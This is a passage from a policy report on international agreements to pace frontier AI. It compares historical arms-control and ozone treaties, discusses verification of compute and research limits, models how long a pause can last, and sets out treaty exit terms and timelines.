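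The chemical weapons talks took nearly five times as long. They progressed "in fits and starts" until relations between the superpowers improved in the late 1980s, according to the body that now enforces the treaty (OPCW, 2020). The 1988 chemical attack on Halabja in Iraq added pressure for a ban.

Verification explains much of the difference in how long the two treaties took, though armies also valued chemical weapons more. The biological treaty has no inspectors, while the chemical treaty has some of the strictest inspections of any arms treaty. The biological treaty was quicker to agree but much less reliable. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, as President Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992.

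*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers turn to norms, transparency and expert networks where formal verification seems impossible. The Soviet programme is a reason not to rely on those alone when breaking a limit would be valuable.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The UN Environment Programme hosted the negotiations. Their first result, the Vienna Convention of 1985, set up a framework for research but did not limit emissions. Two months later, British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

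The United States had moved early. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger the public, and the government banned most CFC spray cans the next year. American producers therefore faced limits that many foreign rivals did not. A treaty also offered them protection from harsher limits because, according to the National Security Archive (2024), the State Department expected courts to force the EPA to impose cuts on American industry alone if talks failed.

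*The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) reports that an alliance of about 500 American companies accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before talks on the Montreal Protocol opened. California's SB 27, the bill to limit the pace of AI, could lead AI companies to do the same, because companies facing a limit that applied only to them would have good reason to want one that also covered their foreign competitors.

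Benedick, the chief US negotiator, found that the European Community was the main opponent. His team once came across an official Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The Reagan administration was divided too. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. They thought a further 30% cut was worthwhile. Reagan overruled several members of his cabinet in June and backed the stronger version. On 16 September, 24 countries signed a protocol that required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

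Governments agreed to limit CFCs before scientists had proved that the chemicals were depleting the ozone layer. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly, and firm evidence that CFCs were causing wider ozone loss came only in March 1988. Governments can evidently accept an expensive limit on the basis of a forecast. But Reagan's advisers could estimate the costs and benefits of limiting CFCs in dollars, and nobody can do that for AI with comparable confidence.

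Substitutes for CFCs helped, although few were ready when countries signed the protocol. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont, the largest producer, had spent about $70 million looking for them in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986. The protocol then guaranteed a market for substitutes, so the large producers could expect to make money from the transition. In 1988 the industry did not expect to produce a leading replacement commercially before 1993, but a year later DuPont planned to start by the end of 1990. An AI company can sell its existing models during a slowdown, but it has nothing comparable to sell in place of the better models it delays.

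The protocol was also easy to strengthen. Expert panels reviewed the evidence regularly, and a two-thirds majority could tighten limits on chemicals already covered without new ratification. The list of chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. A pacing agreement would need a similar procedure, but it could not wait as long for its first limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI is improving exponentially. Finke would therefore impose limits at once and give a new organisation five years to work out when countries could safely relax them.

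### A small coalition and the UN General Assembly

The landmine ban succeeded quickly because its supporters did not wait for the major powers. Six campaign groups began the effort in 1992. In October 1996 Canada hosted 50 sympathetic governments in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to agree on a treaty within a year. Negotiators adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

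The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty discouraged even some countries outside it from using mines, but it proved fragile in a crisis. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, with Finland and Poland to follow in early 2026, all citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The 20 countries whose leaders called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 could probably agree on a limit just as fast, but that limit would do very little to slow AI development unless the United States or China joined.

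Almost every government wanted to ban cloning to produce babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to do so. But the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries permitted. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the treaty attempt failed after the Bush administration fought for the wider ban. The UN General Assembly instead adopted a declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain's representative called it non-binding and said it would not affect British policy, according to the United Nations.

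Advocates of limits on AI could repeat this mistake if those who want a complete halt refuse to support a waiting period.

### What made agreement faster

The choice of host explains only part of the difference in speed. The two governments that hosted their own conferences, the United States in 1921 and Canada in 1996, had a text within about a year. Both failed negotiations took place in UN bodies, but so did the successful ozone talks. In the arms negotiations, Washington and Moscow usually had to agree before any host could make progress. The table lists conditions that seem to have mattered more than the host, and whether they hold for AI.

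| Condition | Earlier example | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few governments had to agree | Three for the test ban | Yes, mainly the United States and China |
| Others could see a breach | Battleships, tests in the atmosphere | Partly: large data centres are visible, but not what they are computing |
| The leader offered a sacrifice | Hughes's 15 warships | No |
| Powerful domestic interests accepted it | DuPont, the US military chiefs | Partly: several AI companies do, but the White House doesn't |
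| Restraint was cheap or profitable | Naval budgets, CFC substitutes | No |
| A crisis had alarmed leaders | Cuban missile crisis | Partly: the Hugging Face intrusion led to talks but not limits |
| Negotiators set aside the hardest part | Underground tests, chemical weapons | Possible, but nobody has agreed what to set aside |

Economic cost is probably the biggest obstacle. *The Tragedy of Productivity* similarly argues that a country that restricted military AI would also have to restrict the AI that makes its economy more productive. Earlier agreements restricted battleships, which had no civilian use, and CFCs, which could be replaced. The argument is weaker against a short delay than against a permanent ban, because a country that waits 60 days for a better model still gets it.

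AI also leaves less time to respond to cheating. A navy that broke the 1922 treaty needed years to finish a battleship, but Finke cites a frontier data centre built in about four months. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers nuclear policy a satisfactory template for AI arms control, but argues that humanity cannot yet achieve such control safely. The template looks less suitable for pacing AI, because most nuclear treaties took years to negotiate and limited weapons that governments already owned.

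A sacrifice by the leading country would be the quickest of the missing conditions to meet. The closest equivalent to Hughes's offer to scrap American warships would be for the United States to impose a waiting period on its own companies before asking China to match it.

Negotiators can also narrow the subject, but doing so carries a risk. In 1987 American officials who wanted deep cuts in CFCs warned that a weak protocol could be "worse than no treaty at all", because it would give a false sense of having done enough. The test ban partly supports their warning, since public pressure for a complete ban faded once the fallout declined. The Montreal Protocol was itself a compromise, but it avoided this problem because its members could tighten it as the evidence improved. A narrow first agreement on AI would therefore be worth having mainly if it included a quick way to strengthen it.

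## Whether limits can be verified and agreed in time

To verify limits on AI, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what the large data centres are training, and what researchers are working on. Chips are the easiest of these to check, and research is the hardest.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides chip inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, making sure declared data centres follow the rules, and finding undeclared data centres.

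The first two tasks look feasible. TSMC does nearly all of the advanced packaging for frontier chips, three companies make their memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore track new chips or, in the worst case, halt production. At a declared site, inspectors could cut the power as a last resort.

Hidden data centres are the weak point in verifying limits. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

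Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s, because its cooling plant is unusually large for the size of the building. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since one with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the 10,000-chip level, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single study, which used public images, but a country trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might still succeed.

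Ten thousand H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about four months at full speed, or about ten months at the 40% of top speed more typical of training. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A cluster at the edge of detection could therefore train such a model within a year, if its owners knew Anthropic's methods.

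backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. The largest training runs are still much harder to hide. Our World in Data gives the highest estimate as about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would keep the same 10,000 chips busy for three years.

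### Checking what declared chips are doing

A limit on the share of compute that goes into research needs a different kind of check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how many chip-hours. The company would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The same logs could also show whether a new model had worked on research before its waiting period ended.

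Dean and Larsen admit that this basic method would not hold up against companies determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is tolerable for a company allowed to use 20% for capabilities. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, which allows only 5%, a company could report 5% and actually use 11%. Tight limits therefore need much better auditing than loose ones.

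Auditors also need to be able to show their evidence. In October 2026 METR was given unusual access to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. That may satisfy the public, but the Chinese government would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the redacted evidence, so an international agreement would need inspectors from both sides.

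Some researchers would rather measure the models than the compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first main stage of training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies agree on levels of loss and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would account for better algorithms, which seem to matter more and more. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before.

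A limit on loss would be incomplete, though. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models in that stage.

### Checking research

An agreement that restricts research has to deal with work that needs few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Nobody could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test their ideas on bigger clusters, which inspectors are more likely to find.

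Of Scher's 28 methods, eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching known AI organisations, five for checking declared chips and three for keeping dangerous models and know-how from spreading. Governments could start using several of them now:

- They could reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.
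- Inspectors could interview researchers, as chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff at the sites they visit.
- Intelligence agencies could watch for hiring and chip rentals.
- Several employees from different parts of a company could sign regular statements that it was doing no banned research. This is cheap but wouldn't stop a capable cheat.

Other methods need more development. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that it had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Inspectors could also review the methods used in every large training run. A secret team that had found a better algorithm would then struggle to use it on any declared cluster.

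The table sets out the position in late 2026.

| What to check | Methods available now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Tracking from a few factories | Chips already sold |
| Large data centres | Satellites, sales and power records | Sites below about 10,000 H100s |
| Use of declared chips | Company logs, resident auditors | Checks built into the chips are not ready |
| Research | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | AI doing research in hidden data centres |

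Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automated research makes it worse. A secret project today needs scarce experts, who may reveal it. Once AI can do the research, such a project will need only chips. Verification would therefore be much easier to set up before then.

### How long an agreement could hold

Detecting a breach helps only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how that time changes during an agreement. In Gan's example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research.

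If the follower secretly breaks the pause, it advances in two ways. One is its own research. The other is diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month and so slows down as the gap narrows. In the simplest version, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*, the gap is *G* and diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of it each month. The follower then catches a halted leader in

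*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

If four-fifths of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion, a leader with a six-month lead has about twelve months before the follower catches up. This response window is the time the leader has to notice the breach and restart its own programme.

Gan then gives each country a payoff for each outcome: 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if the roles are reversed. An agreement has to pass two tests.

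1. Monitoring must deter cheating. A cheat gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if not. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as complying. The chance of detection must be at least that high.
2. Monitoring must be worth paying for. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will refuse any system that costs it more than 1.5.

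Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in the example their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins later therefore starts with more compute and closes the same capability gap in less time. Inspectors then have less time to reach the 32% chance of detection, so they must monitor more intensively, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
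|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the two countries can't agree on enough monitoring to deter cheating.

### Testing the assumptions

Month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The next table shows how far the date moves when one input changes.

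| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | Month 2.5 |
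| The follower has as much compute as the leader and gains nothing from diffusion | Never starts |

The six-month lead is one of the more reliable inputs. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. Finke uses an estimate of about seven months, and Dario Amodei thinks the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

The catch-up time is much less certain, because it depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan derives the 81% share from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured that share. If Chinese developers do more of their own research than the 81% implies, the response window could be too short almost from the start.

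The assumed growth of compute looks realistic for now. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's growth at fourfold a year, which means doubling every six months, and OpenAI's at threefold. These figures measure spending rather than chips, and investors might spend less during a pause. Governments could also limit new chips as part of the deal. In Gan's model, freezing the total number of chips would stop the response window from shrinking.

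Two other assumptions also affect how long the agreement could last. The example counts the leader as having lost once the follower passes it, but in Gan's own simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. If reaching it first is all that matters, the follower gains little by breaking out, and the agreement could last longer. The example also assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while the simulation produces 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to respond to a breakout isn't credible at first. Cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made racing less dangerous.

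A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk under Gan's payoffs, but it also means that a breakout would succeed 68% of the time, and few governments would be content with that. By the same formula, cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would cost about 5.2 on the first day, more than three times what either country gains.

We therefore learn little from the date, but the model is useful for choosing terms. Cheaper monitoring, a right to restart quickly and a limit on new chips would make an agreement last longer.

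### How a country could leave

Finke examined the exit terms of eight treaty regimes, covering nuclear weapons, missile defence, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. The terms mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early, and none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. An AI agreement needs terms for both early withdrawal and planned termination, since most of its supporters expect development to speed up again once it is safe.

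Finke recommends four months' notice for early withdrawal. The period is meant to cover a case where a country outside the agreement has enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice when construction began could resume development by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short. In a sample of 86 agreements, 28% had a notice period of that length or less, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

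The four-month notice period would be dangerous if it also applied after a breach. In Gan's example, a leader that had to wait four months before restarting would need the follower's catch-up time to be at least 10.9 months, but it falls below that about four months into the pause. The agreement should therefore let a country resume development at once when inspectors confirm that another has cheated, and require four months' notice only when a country resumes for other reasons.

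Finke would run the first phase for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would then have to agree to them. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This avoids having to define "safe enough" before anyone knows how, but with a deadline, companies could spend the fifth year preparing to race and lobbying their governments not to renew.

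### Why a compute cap erodes

Finke's study assumes a cap on the compute used in a training run. A fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the cap allows *g*^*t* times as much effective compute after *t* years. At sixfold growth a year, that is 6^1.5, or about 15 times as much, after 18 months. The table compares the sixfold rate with the threefold rate assumed in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

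| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3 | 5 | 9 | 243 |
| Sixfold | 6 | 15 | 36 | 7,776 |

A cap of 10^26 operations would rule out a model like GPT-6 Astra today. If the computation needed to match a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, a developer could match Astra within the cap after 15 months. To keep the cap equally strict, the host would have to lower it by about 14% every month. If nobody lowered it, the cap would barely constrain developers by the end of Finke's five years.

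A fixed cap on training compute would still slow AI progress. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, effective compute would grow roughly 26-fold a year without a cap and sixfold with one. Progress that would have taken 12 months would then take about 22. As long as efficiency gains don't speed up, a cap is therefore a reasonable way to pace AI, though a poor way to halt it.

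A cap on training runs might or might not slow gains in efficiency. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones, so a cap would also hold back some of these gains. Automated research would counteract this effect, because a company could still use the rest of its chips to run AI researchers. The cap would therefore need to be combined with a measure such as Amodei's waiting period.

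### A time budget

How much time governments have depends on how quickly AI goes from automating the work of AI engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts for this transition range from 9 to 18 months. The 90th-percentile estimates range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, meaning that each forecast gives a one-in-ten chance of the transition taking longer than its estimate. The time budget below uses 9 months as the fast case and 3.6 years (43 months) as the slow one.

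The table assumes governments start work on the day AI reaches the first milestone. It subtracts the approximate time each measure would take, based on the response lags measured earlier. A negative number means the measure arrives too late.

| Measure | Months to take effect | Months left, fast case | Months left, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under existing powers | 1 | 8 | 42 |
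| Voluntary accord | 2 | 7 | 41 |
| California's SB 27, if it passes on schedule | 4 | 5 | 39 |
| Ordinary statute | 12 | −3 | 31 |
| Treaty, as fast as the quickest of the seven | 21 | −12 | 22 |
| Treaty, at the median of the seven | 55 | −46 | −12 |

In the fast case, only the first three measures arrive in time, and two of them have done little so far to limit the pace of AI development. Washington's emergency orders have restricted releasing models but not training them, and the White House Accord contains no limits. In the slow case, a statute could pass years before the deadline, but a treaty would still have to be concluded much faster than usual.

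The figures for statutes and treaties are also slightly optimistic, because inspectors can't start work the day a text takes effect. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days just to move chips into declared data centres. Preparation could save much of that time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development, before anyone decides to use it.

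Starting early helps most. Nobody knows when AI will reach the first milestone, but each month of work before then adds a month to every figure in the last two columns. If governments started a year ahead, an ordinary statute would be ready with nine months to spare in the fast case, and the quickest treaty would be ready just in time.

Governments could also use a quick measure to gain time for a slower one. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day waiting period adds about four months, which would extend the fast case from 9 months to 13 and leave just enough time for an ordinary statute. But the companies would have to adopt the wait voluntarily, because a law requiring it would take too long to pass. An informal pause by the United States and China that lasted 18.9 months, as in Gan's example, would extend the fast case to about 28 months. That is enough for a treaty as quick as the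 Washington Naval Treaty, but only about half as long as the median treaty took.
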